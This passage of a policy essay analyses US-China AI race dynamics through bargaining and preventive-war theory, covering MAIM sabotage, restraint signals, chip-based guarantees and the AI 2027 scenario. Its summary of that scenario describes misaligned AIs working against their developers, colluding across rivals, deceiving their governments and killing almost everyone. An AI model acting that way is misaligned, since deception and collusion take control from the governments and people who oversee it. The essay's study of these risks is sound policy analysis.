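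Powell finds the same problem when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A Chinese promise to stop training advanced models would be such a concession, because it would weaken China's position in every later negotiation. He reports Fearon's surprising result that these concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only slightly, and that the danger comes from changing it a great deal at once. This suggests that an agreement tightened in stages would be safer than one requiring China to close its leading projects immediately.

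### Which country is declining

China is the declining state (D) when the American lead in AI widens, and the United States is D when the gap narrows. Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats China as the likely attacker but notes that the two countries could swap roles. Delaney adds that Russia might have more reason to attack than China does, because it has no other way to compete.

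Both governments could also see themselves as D at the same time. China has gained on the United States in GDP for decades but might still fall behind in AI. An American official watching GDP and a Chinese official watching AI could each conclude that the other country's relative strength would grow over time. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes a single measure of strength that both states can observe.

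Nobody can compare rivals' AI capabilities with much confidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, points out that governments can't count these capabilities the way they count planes and missiles. Two governments might therefore both expect to win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. But uncertainty can also prevent an attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it.

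The United States was in D's position in 1953, when it expected the Soviet Union to build a large nuclear force. That year, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ready to strike back instantly might, if it continued indefinitely, drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government would then have to consider, he wrote, whether it had a duty to start a war at "the most propitious moment," though he never started one. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate cause of war, which needs no sudden shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if keeping up its defenses forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. An open-ended AI arms race could create the same temptation.

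Models of this kind also predict that a rising state will not start a war, since it gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak but rising states have sometimes gone to war, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

### The case for racing, turned against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what China would do.

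If superintelligence could break China's nuclear deterrent, an American project to build it would threaten the survival of the Chinese state, and China would have reason to stop the project before it was finished. Because an all-out nuclear war would be no better for China than defeat, Katzke and Futerman think China might try a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. China might judge that the US would hold back from full retaliation because it would also want to avoid a nuclear war. In the model's terms, China would look for an attack with a low c.

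They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing to build it and the United States would not need to hurry. Washington might hide its progress, but a project that size would show up in energy use, construction and supply chains. Or China might believe it could still win, but only if the race were dangerously close.

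Better security would not solve the problem either. If it stopped China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, China would have more reason to attack.

The first of the three ways out may be more plausible than Katzke and Futerman allow. The United States could want a long lead for commercial or military reasons without believing that China was racing to superintelligence. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will ever lead to superintelligence. Those doubts would make a preventive attack by China less likely while they lasted. They might not last long if Washington began a huge AI project, especially since Amodei and others have published essays explaining how the United States could use the result.

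Katzke and Futerman also think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. They dispute the view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, fear that the other side will race can still keep both racing. In one of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. The United States builds it, although it would prefer that nobody did.

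A simple game illustrates the trust dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even weak evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough.

But that result depends on a low payoff for racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would not race. If it got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would always be the better choice. Aschenbrenner agrees with Katzke and Futerman that superintelligence would be decisive. They disagree largely about what a country that built it alone would suffer on the way and whether it could control the result. Katzke and Futerman put the lone racer's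 payoff at 2 because they expect it to face war, a system it may be unable to control, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

A decisive lead would concentrate power, which is a problem even if everything else goes well. Whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company or part of the government, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China. This objection applies directly to the argument of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want a democratic lead partly to protect democracy.

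### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same danger and proposes to make use of it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. The paper, published in March 2025, responds partly to a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors picture the project as a compound in the American desert, within view of satellites and range of missiles. Many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They don't believe China would let the project succeed without trying to stop it.

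They distinguish between two kinds of military advantage. A country with new cyberweapons or drones might be able to subdue its rivals in most conflicts while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A country with what they call a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those deterrents as well, and its rivals would survive only if it let them. The prospect of such a monopoly might lead governments to consider preventive action. It might also tempt a government to accept a high risk of losing control of its own AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

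Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A rival would have reason to carry out the threat whether it expected a project to succeed or to go out of control, since either outcome would endanger it. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and disrupt. They want governments to recognize this and make the standoff more stable.

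The sabotage would begin with espionage and then escalate in steps. An insider might quietly tamper with training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often. If covert sabotage failed, a state could openly attack a data center's cooling systems or power supply, and then use missiles. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. The hope is that states would not need to escalate far, since a government that expected its project to fail would have little reason to start one.

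*Superintelligence Strategy* also includes measures to keep the standoff under control. Governments would make clear in advance how they might escalate, build large data centers away from cities, and agree not to fortify the data centers. The last measure is modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited their defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was following the rules, would help distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. The standoff isn't meant to last for decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will give states an incentive to accept more inspection, so that AI development can continue more safely.

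In terms of Powell's model, MAIM is meant to stop R from rising so fast. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't slow its own rise, for instance by abandoning an arms program, so that its rival has nothing to fear. Under MAIM, R would hold back because it expected its rivals to wreck its AI project otherwise. Proposals for voluntary American restraint are meant to achieve a similar result without that threat.

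MAIM is closest to balance-of-power theory because it relies on each side's ability to hurt the other. Unlike hegemonic stability theory, it doesn't require a dominant state. Power transition theorists would worry that it deliberately keeps two rivals near parity.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

MAIM soon attracted critics. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation wrote a commentary on it, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney later collected the main objections and possible answers to them. Most of the objections concern where the threshold for an attack would lie, whether sabotage would stop a determined country, and whether it would lead to a larger war.

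Unlike a nuclear strike, progress toward superintelligence has no obvious point at which a rival must act. The natural candidate is when AI begins to improve itself, but that could happen gradually. The United States could add a little more computing power each month and never give China a clear reason to intervene at any particular point. One answer is that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, and this probably makes it more careful. Another answer is that small attacks at the bottom of the escalation ladder would show where China's limits were.

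The NATO comparison has a weakness, because AI research inside data centers is harder to observe than a jet on radar. A country that lets one incursion pass can also respond to the next, while a government that waits too long to respond to a rival's AI research may not get another chance. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on inspections and espionage to deal with these problems, so the threat of sabotage can replace a treaty only if much of the monitoring that a treaty would need is already in place.

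One objection to the sabotage argument is that the United States could keep working after an attack by moving its projects underground or spreading training across many sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that underground data centers could take three to five times as long to build, raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and remain vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. China could also sabotage the site during construction. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might have trouble telling an attack from a bug. This answer is strong if superintelligence needs a few enormous data centers, but weaker if researchers find ways to train advanced models with less computing power or in many places at once.

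Sabotage also achieves less than war does in Powell's model, where fighting settles each side's share for good. A ruined training run might delay the United States by only a few months, so China would have to keep attacking for as long as it wanted to hold the Americans back. Hidden attacks are the least likely to cause a crisis, but a government that doesn't know its project is under attack has no reason to halt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge even if particular attacks stay secret, but that helps only if the other side believes the threat.

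The third objection, that sabotage could escalate, is probably the most serious. Data centers support the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on one as a much larger attack than China intended. American leaders might also refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. China's threats might fail to deter them, since it has often issued "final warnings" and then done little. The main answers are that China would start with cyberattacks, which governments already tolerate to some extent, and that most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage. China might also agree to limit its own AI projects, which would make it easier for the United States to accept limits too.

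Remote data centers and precise cyberweapons would make sabotage less likely to kill people or start a war. In Powell's formula, though, a lower cost of fighting makes D more willing to attack. Better planning cannot fully remove this tension, because the same measures that make China's threat of sabotage believable would also make it easier to carry out. MAIM keeps the peace only if the United States responds to that threat by holding back.

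Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it carries them out, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen.

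The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks and a 17 percent chance that it attacks without the United States backing down. These are one analyst's guesses, and the 17 percent includes cases in which the United States carries on in better-protected data centers. Someone who accepted them would still have to take failed deterrence nearly as seriously as successful deterrence. Delaney leaves open whether MAIM would be good. He thinks that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States.

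### A race that neither country wins

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more cautious than *The Manhattan Trap* about predicting preventive war. Citing a RAND study of preventive attack, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again if it saw its rival's AI improving itself very quickly. They also describe how a race could lead to war even if no government deliberately set out to stop the leader. A government that was falling behind might let AI control the launch of its nuclear weapons. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also become more dangerous.

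Besides the old dangers of war and defeat, an AI arms race carries the risk that people lose control of the AI itself, since the most reckless competitor may finish first. In the ordinary theories, a state always wins the struggle for dominance, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the superintelligence might win. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger is greatest in the situation that advocates of racing describe, where one country gains a decisive advantage over every rival. To provide that advantage, the country's AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it.

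The risk of loss of control gives a rival another reason to attack, as adding it to Powell's model shows. In the earlier case where D's strength falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, D never attacks. Suppose that R's project also has a one-in-five chance of destroying everything for both sides after the current period, and that an attack would stop it. The most that R can offer for peace is then worth 4.24 + 0.72c, and D attacks if c, the cost of attacking, is less than about 0.44. Most wars would cost more than that, but a cyberattack might not.

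Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference doesn't address this second reason. Chinese leaders might believe that the United States would leave them alone and still doubt that it could control the AI it was building. To reassure them, Washington would have to show both that its intentions were good and that its project was safe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also question whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see little sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and they trace much of the talk of a race to technology companies and others in the United States. The US government has not consistently acted like a competitor in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They worry that an American effort to win could push China into a race it had not yet entered.

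Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and supporters of a lead would point to this again. The spending shows that China wants a strong AI industry, but not that it is trying to build superintelligence first. This matters because an American bid would provoke a government less if it were already racing, although that government might still attack if it began to lose. A government that is not yet racing could respond to the bid by joining the race or by trying to stop it.

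## The case for credible restraint by the leader

China's reasons for joining the race, or for trying to stop it, depend on what it thinks the United States would do after winning. If the United States could convince China that it would never use an AI lead to destroy the Chinese state, a lead might be compatible with peace. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference works only if China believes this, and several other writers have tried to work out what could make such a promise believable.

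### Ikenberry's amendment

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 to see what the winners of great wars do with their advantage. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build an order they are willing to join. Building such an order takes what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. The winner commits to institutions that limit its use of power and give weaker states a say in its decisions. In return, those states follow rules that mostly suit the winner. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this because foreigners can watch their politics, lobby their officials and see policy changes coming.

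Ikenberry's argument amends hegemonic stability theory. In Kindleberger's version the leader must be able and willing to pay for order, and in Gilpin's to enforce it. Ikenberry adds that the leader must be able to limit itself in a way that others believe, because the power that lets it offer weaker states more also gives them more to fear.

The argument is hard to apply to AI. Ikenberry's leader accepts limits partly because it expects to decline and wants rules that will protect it when it is weaker. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not expect to decline. The states that accepted American leadership after 1945 were also mostly allies or defeated enemies, while the Soviet Union, the one real rival, stayed outside. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, argued in a 2001 review that the Cold War explained Western cooperation better than the institutions did. The institutions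 also did not always restrain the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 without the explicit approval of the UN Security Council.

### Why China might not believe a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AI. Patell and Guest define restraint as the United States choosing not to threaten an adversary's survival, even if its AI made this easy. They call destroying another state's sovereignty "trampling." They doubt that a decisive advantage is certain or even possible, but a mistaken fear of one could also start a war. They recommend restraint out of self-interest, since a war with a near-equal would badly damage the United States even if it won.

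A promise of restraint faces what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, their version of the commitment problem. America's good behavior today is weak evidence of how it would act once AI had freed it from most of its constraints. A penalty that looks enormous today might also be trivial for a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In game theory, a state's "type" is what it privately wants, and standard signaling models assume that this stays fixed. But elections replace governments, and a sincere president might become more aggressive as total dominance came within reach.

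Patell and Guest put the second problem into a formula. Let c be China's loss from a preventive war, V its loss from being trampled, and p the chance that a restrained American government turns aggressive by the time it has its advantage. China holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. If being trampled would be five times as bad as war, China attacks once it puts that chance above 20 percent. If China could stop the American project with a cyberattack and lose only a tenth as much as in a war, the limit would be 2 percent. Precise sabotage that carries little loss for China makes MAIM's threats believable, but it would also make American promises less reassuring.

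### Four ways to pay for credibility

Promises are easy to make, so governments try to make theirs believable by taking on costs. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's scheme, which sorts these costly signals into four kinds by when the cost is incurred and whether later behavior can change it.

A government pays a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later. For example, the United States might fund a large research effort to make its AI systems obey a written rule to respect other countries' sovereignty. An installment cost is also independent of what the government does, but it falls in the future, like the yearly cost of continuing that research.

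China can learn little from either, because an American government that planned to dominate it would spend the money too. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would spend up to 120, because avoiding the war also lets it go on to gain the 100. China therefore can't tell them apart by what they are willing to spend. It would learn even less from spending on this research, since AI companies want obedient models anyway.

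Tying hands means arranging to suffer later if one breaks a promise. The president could vow in public to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage America's reputation. In the example, this works if the damage is at least 100. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, and China wouldn't need to know which type of government it faced. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a United States that no longer needed them.

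A reducible cost is one that a government bears up front and recovers if it behaves well. Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow, in which the United States would keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked China, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals because it doesn't depend on anyone's outrage. But the chips would have to be worth as much as dominance, and the United States might try to take them back by force. It would have to strike the host and China at the same time to recover the chips before the host could destroy them.

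Patell and Guest also propose changes to American law, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and closing loopholes in the rules on covert action. The wording would matter. A 2014 war powers bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no members of the armed forces and last no more than a week. A public rule against first strikes with AI-designed weapons could also alarm Beijing by suggesting that Washington expected to have such weapons soon.

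### Removing the ability to attack

All four signals are meant to show that the United States won't trample China, but they leave it able to do so. A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible, or at least very difficult. It could rely on American AI lacking the necessary capabilities, or refusing to use them even on the government's orders. If China could be certain of this, its safety from trampling would no longer depend on who won the next American election.

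Nobody knows how to provide such certainty. Users regularly get AI models to do things that their developers trained them to refuse. China would have to check every advanced system it knew about and make sure that no secret data center held another. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. AI systems also help to build their successors, so the guarantee would have to carry over to each new generation. Patell and Guest point out that this could itself be dangerous, because nobody could correct a rule that can't be removed from future AI.

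Some of their more speculative ideas apply to weapons instead. In 1986 Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Either side might fool such a weapon about whether an attack had happened. A missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its location. Another proposal is to cut power to key military data centers automatically if sensors detect an American first strike. This would require China to trust the sensors and the United States to trust that China couldn't fake the signal. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept anything like this today.

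### When the rival is unsure

Patell and Guest are least hopeful about restraint when China is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. In that case, even a combination of their measures would probably not reassure China completely. They think the real situation is likely to be easier, because China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to trample China.

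Their formula can show how much these doubts might help. Suppose again that China attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of trampling. If China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American promises have to convince it that the chance of misuse is at most 20 percent. Now suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it. China would then hold back even if it thought Washington was 80 percent likely to misuse the advantage. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American promises would only need to last until then.

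These doubts may not last. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent it. China's beliefs should therefore be roughly accurate. If a decisive advantage were approaching, China would become surer of it each month, and avoiding war would depend more on the promise of restraint. Restraint is therefore better suited to preventing a war over an advantage that was never going to arrive than to making a real advantage safe.

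American statements can also worsen China's doubts about Washington's intentions. A believable promise to respect Chinese sovereignty would have to rule out Amodei's proposal to weaken autocracies from the inside.

### Relying on resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He also proposes that Washington avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate anyone. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he adds better intelligence on rivals' AI and steady investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

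Mazarr's plan centers on resilience. Governments would disperse and defend their data centers, protect power grids and other infrastructure, and prepare their societies to keep working through disruption. They would also keep the ability to retaliate. He argues that MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, not on a standing threat to strike first.

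In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on a related idea from nuclear strategy, that a force able to ride out an attack doesn't have to launch at the first warning. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, so it doesn't require the United States to win the race or slow it down.

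Resilience has a large advantage over restraint, since a country that can survive its rival's lead doesn't have to trust the rival. But if only the United States made its data centers hard to attack, China would lose its means of stopping an American project and gain no safety in return. It might then want to strike before the data centers were hardened. China would need to be confident in its own defenses and nuclear deterrent to feel safe without trusting the United States.

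Mazarr also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can impose its will on the other. If he is right, both sides will have time to adapt. But like MAIM, his plan keeps the two countries near parity, so it gives up the long lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want.

### Guarantees built into chips

Computer hardware might eventually provide some of the assurance that trust can't. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips sealed in a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor. This processor could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chip and block uses that broke agreed rules. To guard against hidden backdoors, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed.

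Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee that such chips might provide. One kind, balance-of-power guarantees, would stop any country from getting too far ahead. For example, the chips could limit the computing power used to train a model, or governments could agree to share access to the best models. Each bloc might also be able to disable much of the other's computing power by withholding a license that the chips need to run. Aarne and Petrie compare this mutual veto to a less explosive version of MAIM and expect countries to use it mainly as leverage in negotiations.

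A sovereignty guarantee would let the United States keep its lead while proving that it wasn't developing anything that could defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer such a guarantee and lagging states to prefer a balance of power. China would have good reason to prefer a balance, because if it accepted a sovereignty guarantee and an unforeseen weapon appeared ten years later, it would have to renegotiate from a much weaker position.

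Both kinds have technical problems. A cap on training compute doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and a country with more chips overall could use them to find those algorithms faster. To verify a sovereignty guarantee in the long run, inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system. The hardware isn't ready either. Patell and Guest cite its designers' estimate that it might take several more years.

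### Agreeing before anyone has won

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best time to make a deal is before anyone knows which country will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. They think a government would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

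The government's choice between the guarantee and the gamble depends on its attitude to risk. Both give it the same share of power on average, so a government that cared only about the average would be indifferent. A risk-averse government, to which each additional share of power matters less than the one before, would prefer the guarantee. A government that valued supremacy for its own sake might prefer to gamble.

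Suppose each government values a share of power at the square root of its size. A guaranteed 20 percent share is worth about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning would therefore accept any guaranteed share above 4 percent. Its rival, with an 80 percent chance, would accept any share above 64 percent. Any deal that gave the first country between 4 and 36 percent would leave both better off than racing.

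Overconfidence could use up most of that room. If the United States thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning and China thought its own chance was 40 percent, the United States would demand at least 81 percent and China at least 16 percent. That would leave only 3 percentage points to bargain over, and if they weren't risk-averse, there would be no deal. But the danger of the race creates more room for a deal, because even governments that are indifferent to risk have something to gain from an agreement if racing might destroy both countries.

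The United States is already ahead, so the outcome is partly settled, and the longer the country waits, the less it has to gain from sharing. With a 95 percent chance of winning, it would agree to share only if it kept at least 90 percent of everything. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make its offer once victory is clear, but by this reasoning that is when it has the least incentive to be generous.

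### Would the promise survive?

Uncertainty about who will win gives both governments a reason to sign an early agreement, but it doesn't give the winner a reason to comply. The loser's 20 percent is worth very little if the country with the other 80 percent can take it away. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help, for instance if two countries verifiably built the terms of a treaty into their automated armies. That would be a foreclosure guarantee, with all the difficulties Patell and Guest describe.

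Supporters of restraint also reply that a country AI had made enormously rich might gain little by dominating others and would lose the world's goodwill. In the earlier example, dominance would then be worth much less than 100, and a modest penalty would deter it. Patell and Guest agree that the loss of goodwill matters but doubt that it could make a promise of restraint credible by itself.

Fear could also lead a government with no desire for conquest to break its word. If the United States left its advantage unused, China might build its own superintelligence. Washington could see that as a threat to its security and, if it doubted China's safety precautions, as a threat to everyone. In the hopeful scenarios, the leader uses its power to prevent China from building one. It would have to assure China that the Chinese state was safe while threatening to use force if China trained a prohibited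 model.

The objection that no promise survives a decisive advantage is therefore mostly right, but it applies less to arrangements that leave China able to retaliate, such as a secure nuclear deterrent or a veto over American chips. Under those arrangements, however, the United States wouldn't have a decisive advantage, and China could use the same power to refuse American safety rules.

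## Which theory each scenario adopts and what its good ending needs

Few people who write AI scenarios name a theory of international relations, so readers have to infer one from the plot. Five questions bring out most of what a scenario assumes:

1. How wide is the gap between the United States and China, and is it growing or shrinking?
2. What does the country that is falling behind do about it?
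3. Why does that country accept the leader's rules?
4. Why does the leader use its advantage for safety instead of domination?
5. What enforces the rules afterwards?

A scenario relies on hegemonic stability theory if the follower accepts the rules because resistance is hopeless or the benefits are attractive. It relies on power transition theory if the danger comes from two countries being nearly equal in power, and on the preventive-war argument if the follower considers attacking because it expects to fall further behind. A scenario can combine all three. If it leaves a question unanswered, its good ending depends on something nobody has described.

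### *AI 2027* up to the decision

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) answer more of these questions than most because their scenario, *AI 2027*, goes month by month. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and present the result as a forecast of one of many possible futures. The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

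In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government begins merging its AI companies into one project at a secure site beside a nuclear power plant. Some officials suggest blockading or invading Taiwan. Chinese spies also plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and they expect only one chance. Stealing now would get them a weaker model, but if they wait, OpenBrain may improve its security and shut them out. The same reasoning can lead a state to start a preventive war, because it may lose the opportunity by waiting.

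They steal a model called Agent-2 in February 2027, using an insider's credentials to copy it in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. But OpenBrain's AIs speed up its algorithmic research tenfold in June and 25-fold in August, so a two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of research at human speed. DeepCent's AIs speed up its research tenfold, and China expects the gap to grow.

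Each government now considers force. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centers if the American lead is threatened. In Beijing, doves want to steal the weights again, while hawks want to act against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. Both governments reason like the declining state in Powell's model, because the Americans are considering a future in which the gap closes and the Chinese one in which it widens. China also tries to open talks on an arms control treaty, but Washington would rather increase its lead, and the talks make no progress.

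In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned (it has goals its developers did not intend) and is working against them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. Each of the scenario's two endings begins with a 6–4 vote.

### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, the American lead grows to three months by November. China's leader understands that American AI could soon bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also convinced him that the technology might escape human control. He offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's executives argue that the president shouldn't stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

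The United States is in the same position as in 1929, able to supply order but unwilling to. Based on the preventive-war argument, one would also expect China to attack at this point, since it is falling behind fast, knows what it stands to lose, and has had its offer refused. In *AI 2027*, China does not attack. Instead, both countries build huge numbers of robots and drones, each on the advice of its own AI, which warns of the other side's new weapons.

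The United States and China make peace in 2029. Their AIs, which are both misaligned and have already made a deal with each other, propose that the two countries replace their existing systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves the AIs that proposed it and kills almost everyone in 2030.

The balance of power between the two countries no longer matters by then, because neither government controls its AI. The AIs, rather than the governments, do the bargaining that Powell describes. They prefer a compromise to a destructive fight, and they solve the commitment problem by building a successor that neither can later turn against the other.

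### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and builds a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December the American lead is gone.

This is what Aschenbrenner meant by cashing in a lead, and OpenBrain loses its whole lead by doing it. It regains the lead because of its chips. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent has a fifth as much as OpenBrain. This supports Anthropic's view that compute matters most. But unlike in Anthropic's good scenario, control of the technology passes to a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, a few of whom fantasize about taking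 over the world.

The leader's reasons for choosing safety have little to do with China. The committee slows down because it fears its own AI and the public is angry. It does so only once: in April 2028, some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, which is superintelligent, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

The follower's behavior is the weakest part of the plot. In December 2027 the two countries have equally good models, but the United States has five times the compute, so China expects to fall far behind. This is among the most dangerous situations that the two theories and the preventive-war argument cover, and *AI 2027* also treats it as dangerous. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. *AI 2027* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* at this point. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merged international project and an inspectorate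 like the one for nuclear energy, and engineers on both sides think verification could work. But the two governments do nothing, because neither trusts the technology enough or wants to look as if it is giving in.

In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI warns the president that trying to win outright could lead to nuclear war, and suggests a compromise as one alternative. He still tries to win outright, because he thinks China may not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

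In the slowdown ending, China doesn't go to war, although it and the United States keep hacking and sabotaging each other's AI projects. The story gives no particular reason for China's restraint. This matters for anyone who wants to use the ending as a model for policy, because the peace lasts for months under conditions in which China has already talked about going to war. A forecast can still fairly leave out a war that its authors think is possible but unlikely, and they admit that this ending involves luck.

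The AIs end the standoff. In July DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China. The two divide the resources of space according to their relative power, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. They also write a generous peace treaty as a decoy for the public. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy treaty.

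To enforce the treaty, the AIs design another AI, again called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold it, and chips that can run only that AI. Each country replaces its old chips gradually and in step with the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of one side breaking the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete. That side would have to fight the replaced 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as everything the other side has. No single step shifts the balance of power by much, and Fearon found that under this condition concessions need not lead to war. The arrangement is also a foreclosure guarantee, a kind of assurance that Patell and Guest say nobody knows how to provide yet.

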